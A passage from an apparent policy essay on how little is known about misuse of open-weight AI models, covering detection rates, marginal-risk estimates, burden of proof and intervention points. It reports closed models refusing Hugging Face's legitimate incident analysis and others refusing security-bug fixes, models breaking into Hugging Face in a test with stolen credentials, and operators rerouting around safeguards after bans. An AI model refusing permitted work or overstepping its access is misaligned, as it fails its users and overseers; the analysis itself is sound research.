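The foundation does not break down the 8,029 items by the model that produced them. Its evidence is strong for the forums its analysts watch, whose members care a great deal about anonymity, but weaker for people who never visit a forum, such as a teenager who uses a "nudify" app on a classmate's photo. The app may run on an open-weight model, but the teenager wouldn't know, and the picture may not show it.

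Casper and colleagues write that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse imagery. They cite the foundation's earlier work and a study by Hawkins and colleagues, which looked mainly at deepfakes of adults and found no models designed for photorealistic images of minors. The claim therefore depends largely on the foundation's observations.

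This is still the best-documented harm from open-weight models. The images themselves are illegal and they circulate, so analysts can find and count them without knowing which model produced them. The count is certainly too low, because offenders also keep material on offline devices and exchange it through encrypted networks.

### Malware, propaganda and surveillance

A phishing email or a false news article rarely contains a watermark or any other sign of the model that wrote it. Investigators usually learn which model an offender used only when the offender leaves a clue in the code, exposes a server, or sends requests through a company that keeps logs.

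Google found that APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, was using malware called PROMPTSTEAL in June 2025. The malware pretends to generate images while it queries a language model through Hugging Face's online interface for commands that help it steal documents. Google reported that the script named the model, the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Because the attackers used a hosted copy, their requests also passed through other companies' systems. If they had run the model on their own server under another name, the script might have revealed little more than the server's address.

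Finding malware doesn't show that anyone has used it in an attack. Google's list of AI-enabled malware also includes PROMPTLOCK, ransomware that Google identified as a proof of concept.

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, shows how identifying an operator differs from identifying a model. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*, analysts at the security company Recorded Future linked the sites through Russian hosting and overlapping security certificates, and found that known Russian propaganda outlets were promoting the articles. All of this evidence would be the same if people had written the articles without AI.

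The Next Web (2024) reported that the analysts believed the network used OpenAI's technology. A year later, Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reported that the network was running uncensored models based on Meta's Llama 3 on its own machines, and identified two specific versions it was "likely" using. If both assessments are right, CopyCop moved from a service whose operator could search its logs to a setup where only the network holds the prompts. Neither finding shows how many readers believed the articles.

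Criminals' own descriptions of their tools can mislead investigators too. The makers of Xanthorox, a service for criminals, presented it as an independent model, but Google found that it relied on closed commercial models whose safeguards the makers had got around. Anyone who trusted the advertising would not have counted it as misuse of closed models.

Sometimes the maker of a closed model discovers how someone is using an open one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The platform can generate a dossier on any phone number, using models that run on local machines and are therefore presumably open-weight. Anthropic knows about it because the builder, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to write the software. Anthropic banned the builder's account,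 but the platform doesn't need Claude to run. If the builder had also used a local model for the programming, Anthropic would have had no account to investigate.

### What closed developers can report

The Mali case is one of many in Anthropic's report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Five other cases concern biology and make up the disclosure of use that could support biological weapons. They show how much a developer can learn from its own records.

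In one case, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used weaker ones. The company judged that the weaker models' help was limited and largely clerical.

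Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant to cause harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. Research like this can also lead to vaccines and treatments. At most, the five cases are possible attempts at misuse, and no one has shown that harm followed. If the same work had been done on a self-hosted model, an equally detailed account would be almost impossible to write, because no outsider would have the messages.

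Even Anthropic could see only part of the activity. The platform behind the grant application accessed Claude through a service that kept no data. After Anthropic banned the accounts it could find, the operator returned within days and changed the software to send biology questions to models with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic could see this change because Claude wrote much of the code, but it had no record of the other models' answers. The company does not say whether those models were open-weight.

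Closed developers also publish totals. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The company also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries, and one operation can create thousands of accounts, so this total isn't a count of attempts at misuse. There is no equivalent figure for self-hosted models, because their users have no accounts to ban.

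Security companies that track misuse of both closed and open-weight models can see less of what happens on the open-weight ones. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on evidence from Gemini, Google's closed model, and on the group's own research and investigations of break-ins. Google can look for misuse of Gemini directly, but it finds misuse of a self-hosted model only if the attack or the attacker leaves evidence elsewhere.

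### How detection changes the comparison

The number of cases that the public hears about depends on how many there are and how likely each is to come to light:

reported cases = attempts × share of attempts reported

Suppose criminals make 400 fraud attempts with closed models in a year and 1,600 with open-weight models. Companies detect and report 30% of the attempts with closed models but only 2% of those with open-weight models. The public then hears of 120 cases with closed models and 32 with open-weight models. Closed models appear to be almost four times as big a problem, although criminals used open-weight models four times as often.

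The calculation is hard to reverse, because nobody knows the real reporting rates. With 32 reported cases, the number of attempts with open-weight models would be:

| Share reported | Implied attempts |
|---|---|
| 20% | 160 |
| 2% | 1,600 |
| 0.2% | 16,000 |

Real differences in use may also explain part of the gap. The most capable models are closed, and some offenders work hard to get access to them. The operator in Anthropic's first biology case came back under new identities after a ban, and Xanthorox's customers were in effect buying access to commercial models. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel, so the number of cases partly reflects that choice.

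The forum warnings against cloud services suggest that reporting rates do differ, at least for some crimes. Offenders on those forums choose local models because no company is watching. The most careful offenders are therefore the least likely to appear in reports, and those who do appear may be unusually careless.

### Little happening, or little seen

Apart from sexual imagery, few cases of severe harm from open-weight models are on record. PROMPTSTEAL, CopyCop and the Malian platform involve espionage, propaganda and surveillance, which can do serious damage, but none is a mass-casualty attack. One explanation is that few such attacks are happening, because few people want to kill on a large scale and those who do may lack materials, money or laboratory skills that no chatbot can supply. Another is that more harm is happening than anyone has noticed.

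How plausible the second explanation is depends on the kind of harm. If each case has the same independent chance d of coming to light, the chance that n cases all stay hidden is

(1 − d)ⁿ

A mass-casualty attack would be hard to miss, and police would probably search the attacker's computer. If the chance of discovering such an attack and tracing it to a model were 90%, the chance of tracing neither of two attacks would be 1%. For a phishing campaign, the chance of tracing the text to a particular model might be 2%. The chance of tracing none of 50 campaigns would then be 36%, and there would have to be about 150 campaigns before tracing none of them was surprising.

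The thin record is therefore fairly good evidence that open-weight models have not yet played a central part in many catastrophic attacks. It is poor evidence about fraud, harassment, and abandoned plans for attacks. It also covers only the models available so far, and open-weight models are becoming more capable.

Better evidence could come from crimes that police have already solved. For every fraud conviction in one region in one year, investigators could check the seized computers for language models and saved conversations, whether or not anyone had suspected AI use. If they found signs of a local model in two cases out of 500, the low number of reports would look about right, whereas 150 cases would mean that most of the misuse had gone unnoticed. The sample would still leave out people who were never caught, and some offenders would have deleted the files.

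Two separate lists of cases could also give a rough total. If police know of a cases, security companies know of b, and c cases are on both lists, the total is approximately

N = a × b / c

If the police know of 30 cases and the companies know of 40, an overlap of 24 would suggest about 50 cases in all, few of them unknown to both groups, while an overlap of two would suggest about 600. Both estimates assume that the two groups find cases independently. In practice, the police and the companies are both more likely to hear about notorious cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

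Controlled trials could test whether uncensored open-weight models help people commit crimes. Researchers could give one group a model and another group only a search engine, then ask both to do a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed for a particular crime. If the groups did equally well, it would be more believable that the model was causing little harm of that kind, however many people had downloaded it. If the group with the model did much better, the lack of reported cases would be less reassuring.

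## What missing usage data do to cost-benefit analysis

A controlled trial can measure how much a model helps people with one task. A government considering restrictions on open-weight models needs a similar comparison for society as a whole. It needs to estimate the release's marginal risk, which is how much more harm people will do with the new model than they would have done without it. It also needs to estimate how much benefit people will get from the model that they couldn't have got another way. Both estimates depend on what people do with the model, and nobody has a full record of that.

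### Capability, total risk and marginal risk

A model's capability is what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it for harm. Total risk is the expected harm of a given kind from all causes. Suppose criminals would commit 1,000 frauds next year without a new model and 1,050 with it. The total risk is 1,050 frauds, and the model's marginal contribution is 50. If criminals already had equally good models, the new model's contribution might be zero, however capable it was.

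An estimate of a model's marginal risk means little unless the analyst names the baseline. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model on one of OpenAI's biological tests, but that other open-weight models did about as well. The model added little to what people could already download, but it would have added far more if no comparable open-weight models had been available.

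Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made marginal risk central to the debate about open-weight models. For each kind of misuse, they ask analysts to take six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
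4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps, each on a different kind of misuse, such as phishing, disinformation or biological weapons. Six were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues stress that these six aren't necessarily wrong, but they don't show by themselves that open-weight models increase the risk. The gaps may also explain why researchers disagreed so sharply. One researcher might worry that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, while another points out that the same information is on the internet.

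Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of two kinds of misuse without knowing how many people used the models. They rated the risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They rated the risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent as considerable, because a fine-tuned model can depict a particular person, works for people who can't use Photoshop, and runs on a phone or laptop. Analysts can therefore sometimes tell whether a marginal risk is small or large without usage data, although they can't put a figure on it.

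Such ratings also go out of date. The low rating for software flaws was based on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. OpenAI reported that its models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, using stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. Those models were closed, so the break-in doesn't show how much open-weight models add to the risk. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

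Marginal risk can also be misleading over a series of releases. If ten releases each raise the number of frauds by 5%, each increase looks minor, but together they raise the number by 63%. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to boiling a frog slowly. It recommends that companies or regulators set a fixed limit on the total risk they will tolerate, then measure each release against it. Bengio and colleagues repeat the warning and say that estimating how a release will change the risk is complex.

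### A US decision to keep watching

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the US Department of Commerce to report on the risks and benefits of powerful open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, invited public comments and received 332. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

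NTIA treated a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. It had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models. It also had to come from future releases and add to the risk from weights that people already had, because a new restriction could do little about those weights. The agency added that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another.

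NTIA's report covered only models with at least tens of billions of weights. NTIA acknowledged that people make sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse images with much smaller models, so the report largely excluded the best-documented harm from open weights.

NTIA recommended monitoring instead of restrictions. The government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act, possibly by limiting access to weights, if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. One quantity to watch was the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. If the runway is now less than a year, agencies have to notice a danger, evaluate it and agree on a response within that time. NTIA wrote that the government didn't yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks. It also conceded that the evidence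 for a restriction might appear only after developers had released the relevant models.

Once a model's weights are released, anyone can test what it can do, which produces valuable evidence. Release produces much less evidence about how people use the model, because most users have no reason to tell anyone. One of NTIA's arguments against an immediate ban, that it would cut off the supply of evidence, is therefore only partly right.

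### A 500-fold range

For one kind of misuse, the expected marginal harm of a release over a year is roughly

expected marginal harm = N × m × p × H × s

- N is the number of users.
- m is the share of users who attempt the misuse.
- p is how much the model raises an attempt's chance of success, compared with using no AI model.
- H is the harm done by each successful attempt.
- s is the share of those attempting it who have no substitute, meaning that they couldn't get the same help from another model or tool.

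Suppose a regulator wants to know how much extra fraud a new model will cause. Trials have shown that the model raises a fraud attempt's chance of success by 10 percentage points, and the average successful fraud costs the victim $20,000. The regulator has only rough ranges for the other terms in the calculation.

| Term | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Users (N) | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who attempt fraud (m) | 0.1% | 1% |
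| Added chance of success (p) | 10 points | 10 points |
| Harm per success (H) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Share with no substitute (s) | 20% | 100% |
| **Expected marginal harm** | **$40,000** | **$20 million** |

The high estimate of harm is 10 × 10 × 5 = 500 times the low one. If the model's benefits are worth $2 million a year, releasing it brings a net gain of $1.96 million on the low estimate and a net loss of $18 million on the high one. Ranges this wide are plausible because OpenRouter's logs covered at most about 3% of open-weight inference in late 2025, and few crimes involving self-hosted models are discovered.

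The regulator could average the harm over all the possibilities, but the average depends on how likely each value is. If every value within a range is equally likely, and the three uncertain terms are independent, the average harm is about $3.6 million, and the release looks like a mistake. The regulator might instead treat every doubling as equally likely, so that 100,000 to 200,000 users is as likely as 200,000 to 400,000. The average harm is then about $1.5 million, and the release looks worthwhile. Without data to favour either assumption, the conclusion depends on which one the regulator chooses.

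An exact count of users would cut the range of expected harm from 500-fold to 50-fold, but it might not settle whether the release is worthwhile, because benefits usually grow with the number of users too. The expected harm per user is between $0.40 and $20. If each user gains $2 a year from the model, the total benefit could be larger or smaller than the harm, whether the model has 100,000 users or a million. To decide, the regulator needs to know how many users attempt fraud and what else they could have used, which download and token counts don't show.

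### Benefits are hard to count too

Kapoor and colleagues' framework covers only risk. They say it can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it includes no method for weighing risk against benefits or counting what people lose if a developer withholds the model. Benefits are marginal in the same sense as risks. A translator who could do the same work as well and as cheaply with a closed model gains little from an open-weight one.

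Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tried to estimate the monetary value of the choice between open and closed models. They collected each model's daily token counts and prices from OpenRouter for May to September 2025 and matched the models to their scores on public tests. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. The average price of open models, weighted by use, was about a sixth that of closed models, and open models scored about 90% as high on a test of PhD-level science questions.

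Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that cost more and scored lower than an available open one, and simulated their users switching to open models. On OpenRouter alone, users would have saved $104–146 million in 2025, or 57–80% of what they spent there. Nagle and Yue extended this to the whole inference market using three estimates of its size, which gave savings of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. Their preferred estimate is $24.8 billion.

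That $24.8 billion is money that customers could have saved by using open models but didn't. To estimate the savings that open models had already delivered, Nagle and Yue ran the simulation in reverse, moving users of open models to closed ones. The result was $350 million to $1.23 billion, less than a twentieth of the unrealized savings. Tunguz found that open-weight models later handled most of OpenRouter's tokens, so the balance between delivered and unrealized savings has probably changed.

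Both estimates for the whole market depend on a small sample. The savings on OpenRouter imply that its customers spent about $182 million in 2025, while the $24.8 billion figure is based on an estimated market of $35.1 billion, so each observed dollar stands for about $190. Nagle and Yue argue that router users are unusually willing to try open models, so the rest of the market probably misses even more savings. That is a reasonable argument about the direction of the error, but it doesn't establish its size.

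Some of the missed savings may also not be worth pursuing. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, an article from Nagle's university, that the $25 billion excludes switching costs, which can be significant for a company that has built its systems around a closed model. Customers may also be paying for reliability or a supplier they trust. Nagle and Yue interpret the gap as a measure of how much customers value such things, beyond price and test scores.

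The estimate of delivered savings has the opposite problem, because it leaves out much of what open models are good for. It doesn't cover fine-tuned models or models that people run on their own machines, and Nagle and Yue call a complete measurement of open-model use "nearly impossible". The estimate excludes a hospital that runs a model behind its firewall because it can't send patients' records to another company. It also excludes a scientist who needs to repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, when a closed developer may have retired its version. Nagle and Yue think open models could be worth more as a basis for research and fine-tuning than the savings they measured.

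Missing usage data can reduce the benefits of open models as well as make them harder to measure. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of open models generally lack the user feedback and logs that closed developers use to improve their products.

Download counts don't show benefits such as Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 to investigate the July break-in. The company had to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. It first sent the logs to leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests as if they came from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune (2026) identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

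Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on its own machines. The company reports that it finished in hours work that would usually take days, and that none of the attacker's data or the credentials in the logs left its systems. The public knows about this use only because Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in open-weight models, chose to describe it.

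Much of this benefit was marginal, meaning beyond what closed models provided, because those models had refused a large part of the work. The marginal benefit could be smaller for the next victim if closed developers offered vetted security teams a version with fewer restrictions. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it processed attack code, which could also make it useful to an attacker.

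### When one capable attacker is enough

The fraud example supports Casper and colleagues' argument from missing records, but catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, is a harder case for them. A single capable group could do more harm than all the fraudsters combined, regardless of how many other people use the model for ordinary tasks. On this view, researchers should concentrate on whether the model could help such a group, which developers can test before release.

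This objection is most convincing when a model adds nothing. The terms in the formula multiply, so if p is zero, the marginal harm is zero and there is no need to count users. But it is difficult to show that p is zero. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang quotes this testimony and adds that in the same month, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

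If p might be above zero, the number of possible attackers matters again. Suppose that a model gives each group working on such a weapon an extra 0.1% chance of success in a given year. The chance that at least one of k groups succeeds because of the model is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵏ

This is 0.3% with three groups and 26% with 300. The answer also depends on what the groups would choose. If all of them already have another model that helps just as much, or if they don't trust AI with the work, the new release adds nothing.

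The objection doesn't remove the need for facts about use, which include the number of such groups, the tools they choose and the alternatives they have. These facts are hard to find in a router's logs, because five people planning an attack would be invisible among millions of ordinary users, and a larger sample of tokens would not make them easier to see. Intelligence work, police files and investigations of failed plots are more likely to help.

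Capability tests also depend on an assumption about the attacker. An expert with a laboratory may gain almost nothing from a model, while a beginner may gain a lot and still fail. Zhang argues that developers often leave this assumption vague, and proposes that they specify six attributes of the attacker before testing: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Two developers who tested for the same kind of attacker could then compare their results.

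The objectors are right that capability tests and threat models should come first for catastrophic misuse. Developers can do both before an irreversible release, and an alarming enough result could justify holding a model back even if only one group in the world would misuse it. But Casper and colleagues are right that these methods can't produce a probability of harm, or a comparison with benefits, without some estimate of who would attempt misuse and what other tools they could use. For fraud, harassment and other harms that add up over many small cases, knowledge of ordinary use is much harder to replace. The original claim that missing records make the work more difficult therefore holds up, although not every risk estimate requires a full record of use.

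### Who has to prove what

When the evidence can't settle whether a release would do more harm than good, the decision depends on who has to prove their case. One rule is to restrict a model until its developer shows that it is safe. The best argument for this rule is that developers can publish a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public. Bengio and colleagues support a moderate version, writing that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including what people could do with them after removing the safeguards.

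A strict version would require proof of safety as well as an evaluation. If Krueger is right about the limits of testing, no model could pass, even one that would do a lot of good.

The opposite rule is to permit releases until someone shows that they are harmful. NTIA leaned this way when it wrote that restricting access would substantially burden the open-weight ecosystem and should require significant evidence of risk. After the July break-in, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, went further and accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also saw no reason to limit American models "on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". His example was Kimi K3, which reportedly fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on, although the figure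 comes from a single developer.

Sacks's point about Chinese models is a claim about substitutes. If an equally capable model is already available from another country, a national restriction prevents little misuse and mostly burdens domestic companies. This argument applies only where an equivalent exists, so it doesn't justify releasing the first model that has a new and dangerous ability.

Permitting releases until someone proves harm also has a practical weakness, because self-hosted models leave few records and real harm might never be proven. When the side with the burden of proof lacks data, harmful models can stay on the market under this rule, just as harmless ones can be kept off it under the restrictive rule. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI policy in general, in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave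 society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

The size of the possible loss affects how much certainty a decision needs. Let q be the chance that a release turns out badly and causes a net loss L. Otherwise it brings a net benefit B. On average, the release is worthwhile if

q < B / (B + L)

If the possible loss is as large as the benefit, the release is worthwhile as long as q is below 50%. If the loss is nine times the benefit, the limit is 10%, and if it is 999 times the benefit, the limit is 0.1%. Suppose the best available evidence puts q between 5% and 20%. That evidence would be enough to permit a release when the loss equals the benefit, and to restrict it when the loss is 999 times larger. The decision would have to wait for better data only when the loss is nine times the benefit.

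The same thin evidence can therefore justify a permissive rule for mild harms and a cautious one for catastrophes, so a government can set a different burden of proof for each. It still needs rough estimates of B and L, which are as poorly measured as the rest.

A government can lift a restriction later, so if it waits for evidence first, people miss only the benefits they would have had in the meantime. But the wait could last indefinitely if nobody says what evidence would end it. NTIA's proposal to set thresholds in advance would help, provided that someone collected the measurements to compare with them.

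### More cautious thresholds before release

In the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in 2026, Tse and colleagues deal with the missing data by calling for more caution before a release. They want a warning to apply to open-weight models at a lower level of capability than to closed ones, because open-weight developers can't watch for misuse or cut off accounts.

They base the thresholds on four considerations:

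- The deployment environment, which for an open-weight model could be almost anything from a hospital to an unregulated personal project.
- The threat sources, meaning the people, errors or faults in the model that could cause harm.
- The capability that would make a particular harm possible.
- Society's resilience, or its ability to withstand and recover from the harm.

A release crosses the threshold when the environment, threats and capability together exceed society's resilience. Capability here means the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, which OpenAI tried to measure for gpt-oss-120b. Beginners' lack of skill isn't reliable protection, because a professional team could remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for anyone to download.

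The assessment puts each model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can release a green model in full with basic precautions. A yellow model calls for a staged or restricted release, and a red one for a suspension. The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed ones. Models that exceed them need the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while those far behind need only light checks. Most small open-weight models therefore face almost no extra requirements, which limits the burden of the precautions.

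Because Tse and colleagues can't measure how open-weight models are used, they call for lower thresholds for these models than are probably necessary. Their framework doesn't say how much lower, and it relies on an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each consideration, so two careful developers could classify the same model differently. If developers set the threshold too high, the public bears the risk, and if they set it too low, people lose benefits that nobody has counted.

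Resilience is particularly hard to apply to an open-weight release. Tse and colleagues write that the same capability can be above or below the threshold depending on the society that receives it. Weights on a public hub reach every country at once, including those where companies that make DNA to order don't check for dangerous sequences. A developer would have to decide which societies' resilience to use when judging whether a model is above the threshold.

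Under the framework, a release's marginal risk also depends on what competitors have released. If another company publishes a dangerous model first, the marginal risk of Z.AI's next release falls, because anyone who wanted that capability could already download it. Each developer could then truthfully report that its own model added little, while the total risk kept rising. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to review periodically whether the combined effect of past releases should change the threshold. But a developer that tightened its own threshold could not make the others follow.

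## Where to intervene when the flow of use is unknown

Others besides the developer could reduce the harm from an open-weight model. A hub can delete the model's page, an inference provider can refuse a request, and a payment company can cut off a website's income. Each is an intervention point, a place in the supply chain where someone could change what users do or can do. Casper and colleagues argue that effective points are hard to identify when nobody knows how people use the models.

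### Share, reach and displacement

Three facts determine how well an intervention works:

1. Share: how much of the relevant use passes through the point.
2. Reach: how much of that use the measure stops.
3. Displacement: how much of the stopped use resumes with another source or tool.

The share of harmful use that the measure prevents is then

effect = share × reach × (1 − displacement)

Suppose people make 1,000 abusive images a day with open-weight models, and 900 of those images depend on files from one hub. The hub removes the files, which at first stops 80% of the 900, or 720 images. If 70% of the affected users then move elsewhere and continue as before, 504 of those images come back, and the removal prevents 216 a day, or 22% of the original total. If only 20% move, it prevents 576, or 58%. The hub's operators can't tell which case they are in, because the displaced users are on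 other sites or their own computers.

The share is easy to overestimate because people who saved a copy of a model don't need the hub again, even if nearly every copy came from there. If only 20% of next month's abusive images require a new download, the effect falls from 58% to 13%, even with the lower displacement.

The formula leaves out the effect on legitimate users. A measure that prevents 58% of abuse by making a popular model unavailable to everyone could be worse than one that prevents 22% and affects few legitimate users. The formula also assumes that displaced users do as much harm as before. Some may do less because their new tool is worse, while others may do more because nobody is monitoring them.

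### An early map of who could act

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* came out of a workshop the nonprofit held with the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2024. It divides responsibility among developers, people who adapt models, hosting services and makers of applications. It lists 15 measures they could take: ten to prevent misuse, two to detect it and three to respond to it. To curb sexual images made without consent, for example, a developer can screen its training data, a hosting service can remove models built to make them, and an application can let users report abuse.

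The map doesn't estimate how much use passes through each group, so it can't show which measure would prevent the most harm. Its table has no column for payment companies, which a year later helped push Civitai, the hub for image models, into banning models of real people. But Partnership on AI noted that one company can belong to several groups. A hub that also runs models for its users can monitor that use much as an application provider can.

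### Developers

A developer can act before any copies of its model exist, so it can reach 100% of the model's use. The remaining uncertainties are how much of a safeguard survives once people alter the model and how many users choose a different model instead.

The image generator Stable Diffusion offers a rare chance to measure both. Its developer, Stability AI, trained the 1.x versions on web images that included pornography. It filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022. Users complained, and the company appears to have gone back to including adult images for SDXL, released in July 2023. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counted the adult content and adult models on Civitai for each of these three generations.

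| Generation | Adult images filtered out | Search hits for three adult terms | Models tagged as adult | Adult models per non-adult model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | No | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x | Yes | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | Apparently not | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

There were about 200 times fewer adult models for version 2 than for version 1. However, the ratios in the last column imply that there were also about 80 times fewer non-adult models, roughly 930 compared with 76,000. People mostly ignored version 2 for every purpose. Filtering may explain this too, since one Reddit user wrote that the community had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make adult images. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or in the community's preferences may also have contributed.

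Displacement was probably high, because anyone who wanted adult images could still use version 1. The figures show that version 2 was little used for this purpose, but not that people made fewer abusive images overall. Filtering would have more effect on an ability that no earlier open-weight model has, since users would have nothing to go back to.

Some filters also work much better than others. Alibaba reported filtering adult content from the training data of its video model Wan 2.1, yet the Wan 2.x family accounted for 62% of search hits for adult video models on Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models. For text models, Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological hazards, and another in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss.

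### Hubs

A hub can remove a model, hide it from search results or require users to register before downloading it. Hubs look like an efficient place to act because a few repositories account for nearly all of Hugging Face's downloads, so moderators could cover most downloads by checking only those repositories.

That works only if harmful models are also popular, and many probably are not. The 34,439 "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai averaged about 430 downloads each. Downloads are usually spread very unevenly across models, so many of these probably had fewer than 200. A model that depicts one private person may also do all its harm after a single download.

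Moderators could search for models by apparent purpose instead. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven terms often associated with abusive image models, such as "undress", and found more than 29,000 models. But the terms included "realistic" and "girl", which also appear in the names of many harmless models. Moderators would have to examine the results, because deleting them all would remove a lot of legitimate work.

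A hub may do better by acting on its most active users. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) studied Civitai's "bounties", public requests in which users offer the site's currency to whoever makes the image or model they want. Of 4,847 bounties collected from October 2023 to January 2025, 323 asked for depictions of real people. A fifth of requesters posted about half of all bounties, and requests for depictions of real people were even more concentrated. Some requests were for explicit images of real people, which Civitai already prohibited.

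Suspending a few accounts could therefore stop a large share of such requests, at least until their owners registered again. Civitai has the records to identify these accounts, but has none on people who make models at home and never post a request.

### Repackagers and local runtimes

Repackagers could refuse to convert models altered for abuse, and could copy the original developer's warnings and licence terms, which often disappear within a step or two of reuse. A few repackagers handle a lot of traffic. If a large one such as lmstudio-community refused, users could convert the files themselves with free software or wait for someone else to do it, though how many would do so is unknown.

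The makers of local runtimes could keep harmful models out of their libraries or add filters to their programs, but a determined user can bypass either measure. Stable Diffusion, for example, came with a filter for adult images that anyone running it at home could turn off by changing a line of code.

A default filter might still stop a teenager who has never edited code. But it would reach existing users slowly, because they would have to install the update, and owners of exposed Ollama servers rarely installed even security fixes. Ollama's makers also can't see the prompts people give local models, so they can't tell how much harmful use a filter would affect.

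### Inference providers, cloud companies and products

Inference providers can refuse requests and close accounts, much like the developer of a closed model. *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, an article by the technology news site 404 Media, describes one provider, OctoML, that had evidence of abuse. OctoML received the prompts that people entered on Civitai's website and generated the images on Amazon's servers. Its executives had said that some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". Both companies introduced new measures against abuse after 404 Media's investigation.

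Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act on misuse. This is true for the use these companies can see, but offenders who worry about being traced tend to avoid them. Suppose 10% of one kind of abuse passes through inference providers, which stop 90% of it, and 80% of the blocked users then switch to running a model at home. The measure prevents less than 2% of the abuse, and the providers can no longer see the users who switched.

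Cloud companies rent out machines that other people use to run models. They can check customers' identities and close accounts after a complaint, but they may not know what a customer is running. In the OctoML case, Amazon was a step further from the prompts than OctoML. The cloud's share of use probably depends on the model's size, because the largest models need hardware that few people own, while image generators often run on a home computer.

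Products matter most for people who would never install a model themselves. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis by the research company Graphika that found 34 services offering synthetic intimate images had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Closing a few of these services could affect a very large audience. But the figure doesn't measure how many images people made, or how long the effect would last if new sites opened using the same free models.

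Payment companies can act without knowing which model a site uses, as long as the site takes money. They have no influence over someone who downloads a free model and runs it at home.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to depict real people. The ban affected a large part of the site. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had found 33,804 such adapters among 221,304 files. Hawkins and colleagues had a similar count, while 404 Media reported more than 50,000.

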